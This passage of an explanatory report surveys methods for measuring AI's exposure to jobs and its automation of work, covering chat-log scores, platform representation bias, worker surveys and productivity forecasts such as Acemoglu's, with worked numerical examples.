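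Claude also judges its own success. In November 2025 it rated 67% of Claude.ai conversations and 49% of API records as successful. Appel and colleagues compared its ratings with a human's on a small set of transcripts and consider them directionally accurate. That standard is reasonable for comparing occupations but loose for an exact percentage. AI judges can be far too generous, as the one in the Remote Labor Index was.

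Effective coverage also leaves out how widely people use Claude. If one data entry clerk in a thousand tried it and it worked well, the occupation would score the same as if every clerk used it all day, as long as enough conversations appeared in the sample. The measure describes what Claude could take over, if the logged conversations are a fair test, rather than what it has taken over. Appel and colleagues say the implications depend on how often the conversations displace work or assist with it.

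### Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure

*Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) combines usage data with the 2023 ratings, because a rating can't show whether anyone uses AI for a task. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but the Claude logs contain no sign of the task.

A task counts as covered if it passes two tests. The 2023 ratings must class it as exposed (E1 or E2), and Claude must have seen enough work-related use of it in the August and November 2025 data. The researchers then give each covered task a weight:

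observed exposure = sum over tasks of (share of working time × weight for how people use Claude)

Fully automated use gets a weight of 1, augmentative use gets 0.5, and tasks that fail either test get 0. As a result, a task no longer scores points for software that nobody uses, and personal conversations no longer make an occupation look exposed.

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers are in occupations that score zero, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. Across computer and mathematical occupations, observed exposure is 33%, compared with 94% for β when both use the same time weights. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI use is far below what is theoretically possible.

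The 33% is described as the share of all tasks in the category that Claude covers, but the formula could produce that number in several ways. People could be using Claude to fully automate tasks that fill a third of working time, or to augment their work on tasks that fill two-thirds of it. An occupation could score 50% if people did every task themselves and asked Claude only to check the results. The score therefore doesn't measure how many hours AI worked in place of people.

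The weight of 0.5 is a judgment, like the half point in β. Massenkoff and McCrory say so, and report that the ranking of occupations barely changes when they make these choices differently. A lower weight would still reduce the scores.

The 2023 ratings could also lower the score by excluding tasks that AI couldn't help with then but can now. This has had little effect so far, because tasks rated as not exposed account for only 3% of Claude use. Leaving out work that people do with other companies' AI may lower the score more. In Anthropic's 2026 survey, Claude users typically thought AI could do more of their work than the observed exposure of their occupation implied.

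For every additional ten percentage points of observed exposure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected 0.6 percentage points less employment growth between 2024 and 2034. The researchers found no such relationship with β alone. This result mildly supports using observed exposure to rank jobs, though it relies on forecasts rather than actual employment growth. They found no clear effect on unemployment among highly exposed workers, and only a barely significant slowdown in hiring for workers aged 22 to 25.

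### Microsoft's applicability score

Microsoft's measure starts from broader activities. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) analysed 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot from January to September 2024. They matched the conversations to 332 work activities that many occupations share, and one conversation could match several activities.

They also separated what the person wanted to achieve from what the AI did. Someone who asks how to repair a printer wants to fix equipment, while the chatbot gives technical advice. In 40% of conversations, the person's goals and the AI's actions had no activity in common. Anthropic's original method can't make this distinction because it assigns a single task to the whole conversation.

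The AI applicability score is:

applicability = sum over activities of (importance to the occupation × completion rate × share of conversations with at least moderate scope)

An activity enters the sum only if it accounts for at least 0.05% of Copilot activity. Scope means how much of an activity the AI showed it could help with or perform, so an activity adds less to the score when the AI's help covers only a small part of it. The researchers calculate the score separately for people's goals and the AI's actions, then average the two. For the AI's actions, they give less weight to activities that involve physical work.

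Interpreters, writers and customer service representatives have some of the highest scores. Among broader occupational groups, media and communication workers score 0.38, computer occupations 0.29, and forest and conservation workers 0.03. The scores correlate at 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' ratings but only at 0.13 with pay.

A score of 0.38 doesn't mean that AI can do 38% of a job, because the score depends on which activities pass the 0.05% threshold. Suppose one activity makes up 60% of an occupation by importance and another makes up 40%. Copilot completes 80% of requests for each, and half of those conversations have at least moderate scope. If only the first activity passes the threshold, the score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. If a slightly lower threshold included the second, the score would be 0.40. Tomlinson and colleagues chose 0.05% because it minimized the number of occupations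 with either none or all of their activities above the threshold. They say that the choice strongly affects the scores, which are more useful for comparing occupations than as absolute levels.

But some of the comparisons look odd. The group containing baggage porters, bellhops and concierges scores 0.30, just above computer occupations. Legal support workers, who are mostly paralegals, score 0.06, although Mouchel and colleagues' ratings put paralegals at 0.86. Bick and colleagues found that measures built from chat logs tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities shared by many occupations. That could explain the first group's score, because people often ask chatbots for the kind of information a concierge would give. The activities are also hard to tell apart. When two people labelled the same conversations, their agreement was only about 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance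 and 1 is perfect, and agreement between people and the AI system was about 0.40.

Tomlinson and colleagues warn against assuming that occupations with high scores for AI actions will lose jobs to automation. Their example is cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers. Banks then opened more branches because each one was cheaper to run, and the number of tellers rose.

The scores have since gone up. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applies the measure to Microsoft's workplace chatbot, M365 Copilot Chat, and gives computer and mathematical jobs a score of 0.64, more than double the 2024 score for computer occupations. AI improved a great deal between the two measurements, but the newer score also comes from a different product, used mainly at work. The score would rise if more kinds of activity passed the threshold, even if AI handled each one no better than before.

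## Whose work the conversations represent

Chat logs record only the work people do with AI. If a week's log has 1,000 conversations about drafting contracts, AI might have helped with every contract written that week or with one in a hundred. Calculating the share requires the total number of contracts, or the total hours people spent on them, and the logs include neither. Chatbot users also aren't a representative sample of the workforce, so even comparisons between occupations can be misleading.

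### What goes into a share of conversations

Bick and colleagues split the number of conversations about a task into three parts:

conversations = ω × a × n

Here ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and n is the number of conversations they need each time. Suppose 30% of people who write reports and 30% of people who debug code use AI for that task. If report writing is four times as common but debugging takes 12 times as many conversations each time, the log will contain three times as many conversations about debugging. The adoption rates are the same, so the higher count doesn't mean that AI has spread further among people who debug code.

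The log also can't show how much AI adds to total output, because the mix of conversations could be identical whether people use AI for a tenth of all work or for four-tenths. If AI makes the work it helps with 25% more productive, the overall gain is 2.5% in the first case and 10% in the second.

Occasionally a study reports how much working time a task takes as well as how often people use AI for it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026), Anthropic found that data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions and estimated that it took up 27.6% of their working time. Data analysis therefore has a somewhat larger share of sessions than of working time, but these figures don't show how much of the analysis AI does, which could be a twentieth or most of it.

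### The occupations a platform reaches

The second problem is who uses the platform. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compare each occupational group's share of US workers with its share of Claude conversations in February 2026:

| Occupational group | Workers | Claude.ai chats | Claude API records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 3.4% | 32.3% | 51.7% |
| Arts, design and media | 1.4% | 10.4% | 5.2% |
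| Office and administrative support | 11.8% | 9.4% | 17.6% |
| Food preparation and serving | 8.8% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Transportation | 8.9% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Yin and Ogut argue that a score built from such data mixes how applicable AI is to an occupation with how well the platform represents that occupation:

platform score = representation × true exposure + task selection + noise

Representation is an occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of workers. It is about 9.5 for computing workers and 0.08 for food preparation workers. True exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks where AI could replace or assist the worker at comparable quality, so even a perfect correction for differences in representation would produce an exposure score, not the share of tasks automated.

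An imaginary economy with two occupations shows the bias and the correction:

| | Programmers | Cooks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers | 20% | 80% |
| Share of conversations | 80% | 20% |
| Representation | 4 | 0.25 |
| True exposure | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Platform score | 2.4 | 0.075 |
| Platform score ÷ representation | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Programmers are twice as exposed as cooks, but their platform score is 32 times as high. The bias also raises the average for the whole economy, which is 0.36 when true exposure is weighted by workers and 0.54 when it is weighted by conversations.

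Dividing by representation gives the right answers here because I assumed no task selection, meaning that the programmers in the log bring a fair sample of their work.

If they mostly use AI for coding that it does well, the exposure of their logged work might be 0.9. Their platform score would then be 3.6, and dividing by 4 would give 0.9 instead of 0.6. Yin and Ogut can't remove this part of the bias, because no representative data source links workers' time to the tasks in the logs.

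The correction is also useless when the score is only a share of conversations. Dividing the programmers' 80% by 4 just gives their share of the workforce, 20%.

### How the choice of platform changes the results

Yin and Ogut estimated how employment in exposed occupations changed after 2022, using 13.1 million census survey records from 2015 to 2024. They kept the method the same and changed only the exposure score. Among the scores they hadn't reweighted, the estimated fall in employment ranged from 0.116 to 0.222 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, a 1.9-fold difference. Both extremes came from scores based on conversations in Claude's chat product, one from December 2024 and the other from February 2026. The later conversations can't have affected employment between 2015 and 2024, so the difference must come from the scores.

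Yin and Ogut also rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure score separately for Claude's consumer chats and its API, which mostly serves businesses and developers. In all three samples, the consumer version pointed to a fall in employment and the API version to a rise, but none of the rises was statistically distinguishable from zero. The signs differed only for this composite score. When they used the API's plain conversation shares instead, they found a fall in employment.

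They attribute the opposite signs to differences between the two channels' users, since both channels run the same models and go through the same classifier. But the API data count each request separately, so a coding agent that makes many requests for one job gives computing occupations more weight without adding users.

Reweighting the scores to match the workforce shrank the estimates considerably:

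| Outcome and score | Original estimate | Reweighted estimate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, observed exposure | −0.139 | −0.010 | 93% |
| Employment, Microsoft Copilot score | −0.191 | −0.110 | 42% |
| Projected growth 2024–34, observed exposure | −0.70 | −0.38 | 45% |

All estimates are in percentage points per standard deviation of exposure. The Copilot estimate shrank less, as Yin and Ogut expected, because Copilot's mix of occupations is closer to the workforce's.

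The 93% may exaggerate the bias. Observed exposure uses the number of conversations mainly to decide whether a task has enough use to be counted, so a group with 9.5 times its fair share of conversations doesn't get a score 9.5 times too high. Dividing computer programmers' 75% by 9.5 would give 8%, which is implausibly low as a measure of AI's relevance to programming. The results are evidence that the estimates depend on whose conversations went into the score, but weaker evidence of what the correct estimate is.

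The choice of weights also changes which workers look most exposed. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are near the top of the original ranking, but customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replace them after reweighting. Yin and Ogut calculate that if a $10 billion retraining fund were allocated based on platform use, 39% of the money would go to occupations that aren't classed as exposed after reweighting. An occupation can be rare in the logs because AI is of little use to it, because its workers lack access to AI, or because they have already lost the relevant tasks.

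### A survey that includes people who don't use AI

Bick and colleagues avoid some of these problems by surveying workers instead of analyzing conversations. They surveyed nearly 14,000 US workers through an online panel weighted to match the population, so the sample is nationally representative in demographics and occupations but isn't random.

The survey showed workers the ten most important O\*NET activities for their occupation and asked which ones they did. People who used AI at work then picked the activities it regularly helped them with. This produced two indexes: the share of workers in each occupation who use AI, and the share of people doing each task who use AI for it. Both indexes count people who do the work without AI, which gives them the denominator that logs lack.

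| Adoption rate | Occupations above this rate | Tasks above this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 80% | Over 40% |
| 50% | 40% | Under 3% |
| 70% | 16% | None |

By May 2026, 45% of workers used AI for their jobs, up from 33% in August 2024. Bick and colleagues call adoption "widespread but shallow" because AI has reached most occupations, but for almost any task, fewer than half of workers use it. Even for the most common use, reading documents to gather technical information, only 61% of the people who do that task used AI. In occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, workers use it for different parts of the job.

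How well exposure scores predict these rates depends on the score. For occupations, Bick and colleagues report a range from 5% of the variation explained by α to 53% by the AIOE, with ζ at 50%. That range excludes suitability for machine learning, which explained less than 1%. For tasks, the figures ran from 7% for α to 44% for ζ.

Some predictions based on ζ were far off. The predicted share of medical secretaries using AI was 61%, but only 17% used it. Among construction equipment operators, 61% used AI, compared with a prediction of about 20%. The rate for a single occupation can be based on as few as 20 respondents, so some of these gaps may be due to chance.

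The scores are much worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI. ζ and the AIOE each explain 8 to 9% of the differences in AI use between individual workers. The task explains about 11% of the variation in whether someone uses AI for it, and the task and the person together explain 44%. Some people use AI for much of their work while others with the same tasks hardly use it, and a single score for each task can't reflect that.

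Exposure scores fit conversation counts less well than they fit the survey. *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) compared seven scores with Claude use in 586 occupations and found that none explained more than about 13% of the variation. The scores ranked occupations reasonably well but did not capture how heavily a few of them used Claude. Programmers and software developers accounted for over 13% of usage.

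### Editing that belongs to every job

The survey and the logs also differ on what people use AI for. Bick and colleagues compared them across 332 activities and found that the survey's correlation with the logs was 0.34 for Claude, 0.11 for ChatGPT and 0.10 for Copilot. Correlations between the logs were also low, from 0.08 to 0.38.

Much of the disagreement comes from a few activities with generic names. "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of ChatGPT use, but only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists that activity. Far more people than that edit documents, but O\*NET counts their editing as part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a legal document.

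A classifier that reads a conversation usually doesn't know the user's job. If an economics professor asks for help analysing data for a paper, the matching O\*NET activity is researching topics in their area of expertise. The classifier might instead choose analysing data to identify trends, an activity O\*NET doesn't list for economics professors. Anyone who then counts conversations by occupation will credit the professor's work to another job. Such errors could explain why the ten largest activities make up 46 to 61% of use in the logs but only 22% in the survey.

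The classifier may still be right about what the AI did. Analysing data is a fair description of the professor's conversation, and Bick and colleagues suggest logs may be better suited to a list of basic activities than to O\*NET's occupational tasks. Grouping the 332 activities into nine broad ones raises the survey's correlation with Claude and ChatGPT to between 0.5 and 0.6, although its correlation with Copilot reaches only 0.2.

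### Why adoption still isn't automation

The survey asks whether AI helps with a task, so a 60% adoption rate doesn't mean that AI does 60% of the work. Suppose 100 people each spend ten hours a week preparing reports, and 60 of them use AI:

| What AI does for the 60 users | Hours AI takes over | Share of the 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests titles | Almost none | About 0% |
| Takes over two hours of drafting each | 120 | 12% |
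| Prepares the reports without them | 600 | 60% |

Adoption is 60% in every row. The survey also measures how many workers do a task but not how long they spend on it, so it can't supply the 1,000 hours either.

High AI use can go with good job prospects. When Yin and Ogut replaced the exposure scores with survey-reported AI use, each standard deviation of additional use was associated with projected employment growth 1.67 percentage points higher. This may reflect the professional jobs where AI use is common more than the effect of AI itself, but it fits poorly with the idea that heavy use means replacement.

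Employers' accounts suggest that the effects are more gradual. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (not the Microsoft paper of the same name), Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Reduced hiring could mean that AI has taken over some of the work, but the number of jobs left unfilled wouldn't show how much.

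### What Claude users think AI could do

Anthropic's June 2026 report includes a survey with a more direct question about automation. About 9,700 Claude users estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do "entirely on its own" today, choosing from five bands ranging from "almost none" to "nearly all". Their estimates were typically above their occupation's observed exposure and below its theoretical exposure.

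Anthropic concludes that respondents "use AI for more than we give it credit for", but the gap between their answers and observed exposure doesn't prove that the logs miss any use. The question was about what AI could do, while observed exposure is based on what people use Claude for. Someone could correctly answer that AI can do half of their tasks and still do all of them personally.

The wide bands also make the answers easy to exaggerate. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026), says in its headline that about half of Claude users think AI can already do more than half of their work. According to the article, 33% chose the 30–60% band, 14% chose 60–90%, and about 4% chose the top band. Only the last two groups, 18% of respondents, clearly put the figure above half. If the top band starts at 90%, the average answer could be anywhere from about 22% to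 51%.

The logs probably undercount AI use. Each company's logs cover only its own products, while many people use several companies' products. The early Claude and ChatGPT studies also left out employer accounts, as Bick and colleagues note. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, now that agents work through long tasks with little conversation. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. An agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, but a count of chats would miss most of this activity. Surveys of workers can miss it too, along with unnoticed AI features in ordinary software.

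The users' estimates may be too high for the workforce as a whole. About 30% of respondents had computing jobs, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also dropped people with fewer than five recent sessions, which removed many who had found little use for Claude. Comparing respondents with others in their occupation doesn't fully correct for this, because an accountant who uses Claude every day may have work better suited to it than one who doesn't.

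Nobody checked the estimates against finished work. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share of tasks AI could do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. The experienced workers may know parts of the job that newcomers overlook, or the newcomers may have easier tasks. People who delegated more to Claude gave higher estimates, either because they had seen what it could do or because they already believed it was capable.

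### The hours that would settle it

Calculating a true automation share requires the hours people spend on each task, with and without AI, from a representative sample of workers. Suppose a company processes 1,000 invoices a week, and each takes a person six minutes without AI, for a total of 100 hours. If AI processes 400 of the invoices and a person spends 1.5 minutes checking each one, people spend ten hours on those and 60 hours on the other 600. The total falls from 100 hours to 70, so the automation share for this task is 30%.

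A log of 400 requests or a survey showing that every clerk uses AI would not be enough to calculate the 30%. That also requires the total number of invoices, the time each one takes by hand and the time people still spend when they use AI. The six minutes by hand are the hardest to find once everyone uses AI, because nobody does the task without it any more. A company could measure them before introducing AI, or by having randomly chosen staff work without it for a while.

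For the economy as a whole, Yin and Ogut recommend linking platform logs to representative surveys of AI use and to data on how long tasks take. They caution that their own reweighting doesn't measure the share of working time that AI performs.

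## Turning exposure into an estimate of automated work

Hardly anyone has data on hours worked before and after AI adoption that would show how much work AI has taken over, so forecasters usually start from an exposure score and multiply it by estimates of the factors it leaves out. Two of the forecasts below start from the same exposed share of work but differ by a factor of 30 because they use different estimates for the other factors.

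### The five factors

The automation share is a sum over tasks, with each task weighted by its share of all work. The part of each task that AI does can be split into four further factors:

automated share = Σ wᵢ × eᵢ × cᵢ × pᵢ × uᵢ

Suppose a company spends a tenth of its payroll on processing invoices:

| Factor | Meaning | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| w | The task's share of all pay | 0.1 |
| e | 1 if the task is exposed, 0 if not | 1 |
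| c | Part of the task AI can complete, less the time people spend checking | 0.8 |
| p | Part of that for which AI is cheaper than people | 0.5 |
| u | Part of the profitable use that the company has adopted | 0.4 |

Invoices add ten percentage points to the company's exposed share. They add eight points to the share AI could do, four to the share that would be profitable to automate, and 1.6 to the share AI does now.

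The second factor would be unnecessary if anyone measured the third one well, since c is zero for a task AI can't do. It is in the formula because most scores start with a yes or no. The kinds of score covered so far supply these factors:

| Source | Exposed | Part AI completes | Profitable | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 exposure labels | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2023 automation index | Yes | In wide bands | No | No |
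| Patent and ability indices | Ranking only | No | No | No |
| Chat logs | Tasks that appear | Success rate on logged requests | No | Some use, but no total |
| Worker surveys | No | No | No | Yes |

Exposure scores don't include the weights needed to estimate how much work is automated. Those have to come from data on pay or hours. Pay data usually exist only for whole occupations, so a forecaster still has to decide how much each task counts within a job. Massage therapists' exposed tasks take up little of the working day, so an average that counts every task equally would make their exposed share almost three times too high. Weighting tasks by estimated hours corrects this if the estimates are good.

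Some newer scores combine several factors in one label. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if current technology can do a nontrivial share of its core well and reliably enough, at a workable cost. It separately records whether the technology would substitute for labour. This is closer to an automation share, but the lower of its two "economically exposed" levels still describes tasks in which people remain central. The atlas's totals also include tasks that ordinary software or robots could do without modern AI.

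Multiplying averages for the whole economy can also give the wrong estimate. Suppose an economy has two equally large tasks. AI can do all of the first and 20% of the second, and using it is profitable for only one of them. On average, AI can do 60% of the work and is profitable for 50%, which multiply to 30%. The true share is 50% if the profitable task is the first one and 10% if it is the second. Every forecast below multiplies at least some averages, because nobody has data on all five factors for each task.

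### Acemoglu's estimate, step by step

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, set out the calculation that most later forecasts adapt. It estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. A result known as Hulten's theorem makes this simple:

TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

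For the first term, Acemoglu starts with the automation index that GPT-4 produced for Eloundou and colleagues. He reads its codes as the percentage of a task's activities that AI could affect and sets every task at 50% or below to zero. That leaves 4,089 tasks, about a fifth of the list. He combines them into occupations, weights the occupations by their total pay from 2019 to 2022, and finds that 20% of the work is exposed (19.9% in the working paper). He assumes that the exposed share of GDP is the same.

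Acemoglu then adjusts for profitability. He takes an estimate that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision and applies it to all exposed tasks, which gives 0.23 × 0.20 = 4.6% of the economy.

The cost saving comes from two experiments. ChatGPT made people 40% faster at short professional writing tasks, and an AI assistant made customer service workers about 14% faster, for an average of 27%. Labour makes up 53.5% of costs in the industries concerned, so the saving on total costs is 0.27 × 0.535 = 14.4%. Multiplying this by 4.6% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years.

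The same multiplication in a slightly different order gives a useful intermediate number:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed work | | 20% of pay |
| Exposed work that is profitable to hand to AI | 20% × 0.23 | 4.6% of pay |
| Labour cost saved | 4.6% × 0.27 | 1.2% of pay |
| Productivity gain | 1.2% × 0.535 | 0.66% |

If AI saved 27% of the labour on 4.6% of paid work, people would have 1.2% less paid work to do. That figure isn't in Acemoglu's paper, but it is the closest thing in the calculation to an automation share. The 20% exposure figure is about 16 times as large.

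Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% is probably too high. In both experiments, the tasks were easy for AI to learn because they had clear measures of success. Other exposed tasks, such as diagnosing a patient or advising a client, depend more on context. He classifies about 73% of the exposed work as easy and assumes that AI saves only 7% of labour costs on the rest, which is half the saving in the customer service experiment. These assumptions lower the estimated gain to 0.53%. GDP would grow somewhat more than productivity, by 0.93 to 1.16% in his simpler version, because firms would also invest more.

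The task selection and the cost saving don't fit together well. Under the index's original definitions, AI could do at least 90% of the work in the tasks that pass Acemoglu's cut-off. But the 27% saving comes from experiments in which people did the tasks with a chatbot's help. If AI saved 90% of the labour on the same 4.6% of the economy, the productivity gain would be 2.2%. Acemoglu acknowledges that both the index and the experiments mix automation with assistance, and he uses them to estimate the two effects together. That is reasonable for a productivity forecast, but it makes the result hard to interpret as an amount of work automated.

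### Where the 23% comes from

The profitability estimate is from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), a study of which tasks a business would pay to automate. *Beyond AI Exposure* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have gone bad makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera that did it perfectly would save about $14,000 a year. That is much less than the cost of building and maintaining the system, so the bakers would keep checking the ingredients.

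The researchers repeated this comparison for 414 vision tasks in US businesses outside farming. They asked people who knew each job how accurate a worker had to be, then estimated the cost of a system that matched that accuracy. The cost included engineering, collecting data, training, and running the system for five years. A large firm can spread the fixed costs over more work, so the same task can be worth automating at a hospital chain but not at a small clinic. Firms would find it profitable to automate tasks that account for 23% of the wages paid for vision work.

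Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* adds that about 80% of vision tasks are technically feasible to automate. Most of the drop from 80% to 23% comes from the cost of adapting AI to each business.

Acemoglu describes the 23% as the share that firms could profitably automate within ten years, but Svanberg and colleagues describe it as the share that firms could profitably automate at today's costs, with each firm building its own system. The difference could be small if costs fall slowly. Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the paper with Svanberg, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that vision tasks would take decades to become economical for firms even if costs fell by 20% a year. Acemoglu also tried a scenario with rapidly falling costs, in which the 23% rises to 30% and the productivity gain rises to about 0.9%.

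A bigger problem is that an estimate for computer vision may not apply to language models at all. In a footnote, Acemoglu calls the extension "not an innocuous step" and explains, "I do not have another source for such an estimate". Brookings argues that the two technologies are similar enough to have similar economic effects, and that computer vision has a longer record of cost data.

Fixed costs are the main reason the vision figure is so low, though, and they matter much less when millions of customers share one language model. The bakery can't afford the camera because it would have to pay for a system trained on its own ingredients. If a baker wants help writing to a supplier, the bakery can rent a chatbot that another company has already trained, for a few dollars a month. Large firms still spend money connecting language models to their records and checking the results, so the right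 figure is probably below 100%.

Acemoglu's estimate is very sensitive to the share of exposed tasks that are profitable to automate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, the more recent study of vision tasks, puts that share at about 11% for individual firms, which would lower his estimate to 0.32%. If every exposed task were profitable to automate, the estimate would be 2.9%.

### What the estimate leaves out

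Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity. It could take over tasks, help people with tasks they still do, make machines better at tasks they already do, or create new tasks. His estimate covers the first two. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same list to examine why his forecast is so much lower than those of many other economists.

One objection is that AI keeps improving. The list of exposed tasks reflects judgments made in 2023, and the writing experiment used a version of ChatGPT that is now several generations old. But the ratings Acemoglu uses allow for future software built on the models of the time, and he expects slow adoption to hold back the gains anyway. He notes that less than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and that one study of earlier digital technologies estimated that large productivity gains took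 20 years or more to appear.

These are good reasons to expect a delay between a new capability and its economic effect, but the 2019 figure is a poor guide to language models. By May 2026, 45% of US workers in Bick and colleagues' survey used AI for their jobs. Many may have used it without their employer investing anything.

New tasks are harder to estimate. Acemoglu thinks they could matter more than anything in his calculation, but says nobody knows what they will be. "What are the apps that are really going to change how we do things?" he asks in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* He also points out that some could be harmful, such as making deepfakes or more addictive social media. In a very speculative example, such activities add 2% to GDP but leave people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption.

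The estimate also leaves out faster scientific research. Acemoglu accepts that AI could change how science works, but in 2024 he thought large advances of this kind were unlikely within ten years. This exclusion is the one most likely to make the forecast too low. If AI speeds up research, it can raise productivity in tasks that exposure scores don't cover, including tasks AI never performs, and changing the 20% or the 23% would not account for that effect.

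### Three other estimates

Arnon uses the same formula but reads the automation index differently, so he starts with 40% of labour income exposed instead of 20%. He keeps Svanberg and colleagues' 23%, so just under 10% of GDP is affected. With a labour cost saving of 25%, the equivalent of Acemoglu's 1.2% would be about 2.3% of pay.

Arnon's most quotable figure is that 42% of jobs are exposed, meaning that AI could automate at least half of the activities in each. Like other counts of jobs above a cut-off, it is a poor measure of how much work would disappear. It is close to the 40% of labour income only by coincidence, because the 40% weights each job by its pay and by the share of its work that AI could do.

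Arnon also adds an adoption rate that rises over time, which Acemoglu's formula lacks. He bases it on computers, the internet and cloud computing, which 40 to 50% of workers were using about ten years after launch. He projects a productivity gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The later figure is larger partly because he assumes that the labour saving will grow to 40% and that more tasks will become profitable to automate. Bick and colleagues' 45% adoption figure came less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, so Arnon's adoption curve may be too slow. However, a worker who uses AI for one task counts as a full adopter in a survey, while Arnon's rate is supposed to cover all the tasks worth automating.

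Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran an experiment instead of assuming that the technology is fixed. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers completed tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the others used one of 13 language models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by about 8%. If that continued for ten years, the tasks would take 57% less time.

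Merali uses these results in Acemoglu's framework to estimate that better models could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. Merali takes the 19.9% figure from Acemoglu but describes it as the share of tasks that "can be automated". Acemoglu calls those tasks exposed, and he keeps only 23% of them in his next step. The people in Merali's experiment also still did the tasks themselves, so the time savings are evidence about assistance rather than automation.

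The 20% result depends on counting most of the exposed work. If AI affected only 4.6% of the economy, people would need to be more than five times as productive at that work to raise total output by 20%. If it affected 19.9%, they would only need to be twice as productive, and a 57% cut in time is slightly more than enough for that. Merali's estimate assumes that running the models stays cheap, which is a better assumption for chatbots than for custom vision systems.

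Applying one rate of progress to every exposed task is less convincing. AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing but by only $0.34 on tasks that required several steps with other software. Participants had a basic chat window with few tools, so today's agents might do much better on the multi-step tasks. In the same experiment, newer models produced better work on their own, but the quality of the work people did with them stayed about the same. People seem to have stopped once the result was good enough. An estimate based on assisted workers could therefore miss some of what AI could do alone.

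Anthropic's growth estimate starts from Claude conversations instead of the 2023 ratings. In the original version, Claude estimated from the conversations that it cut the time for a typical task by about 80%. If the whole economy achieved such savings on the tasks in those conversations over ten years, US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year. Appel and colleagues then allowed for tasks at which Claude fails, which reduced the figure to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. After a decade, productivity would be 10 to 13% higher than otherwise.

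This method avoids guessing which tasks AI can help with. But the 80% is probably too high for the work as a whole, because the transcripts leave out any later checking and people choose which tasks to bring to Claude. Appel and colleagues also found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The estimate has no separate factor for profitability, and it assumes the adoption that Arnon tries to predict.

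| Estimate | Exposed work | Saving on affected work | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% of pay, of which 23% is profitable | 27% of labour cost | 0.66% in ten years |
| Arnon | 40% of pay, of which 23% is profitable at first | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Merali | 19.9% of tasks | 8% less time per year of model progress | About 20% in ten years |
| Appel and colleagues | Tasks in Claude's logs | About 80% of time, before failures | 1.0 to 1.2 points a year |

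The last column mixes total factor productivity with labour productivity, which also rises when firms invest in more equipment. That can't explain most of the gap. Changing one input at a time in Acemoglu's formula shows what does:

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Exposed share of 40% instead of 20% | 1.3% |
| Labour saving of 80% instead of 27% | 2.0% |
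| All exposed tasks profitable instead of 23% | 2.9% |
| All three changes | 17% |

The profitability factor makes the largest difference and has the least evidence behind it. Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works best for small changes, so the 17% isn't a forecast, but it shows how someone could accept Acemoglu's method and still reach a number 26 times his.

### The gap between what robots can do and what they are worth paying for

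Robots show most clearly how much the profitability factor can matter. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks.

These two figures are shares of different things. The first is a share of physical work, and the second is a share of all work. 최 (2026), in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, a Korean news report on the study, gives the number needed to compare them, which is that physical tasks take up 46% of working time. If the 0.3% is also weighted by time, the comparison looks like this:

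| | Share of physical work | Share of all work |
|---|---|---|
| Robots can do it | 74% | 34% |
| Robots can do it more cheaply than people | About 0.7% | 0.3% |

Either column can be used, but 74% and 0.3% are measured on different bases, so comparing them makes the gap look more than twice as wide as it is. When both figures use the same basis, robots are cheaper than people for just under 1% of the work they can do.

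The 74% is itself a generous estimate, because it includes tasks that robots can do only in limited settings, such as an assembly line designed around them. A robot that can sort parts on such a line might be useless in a cluttered repair shop.

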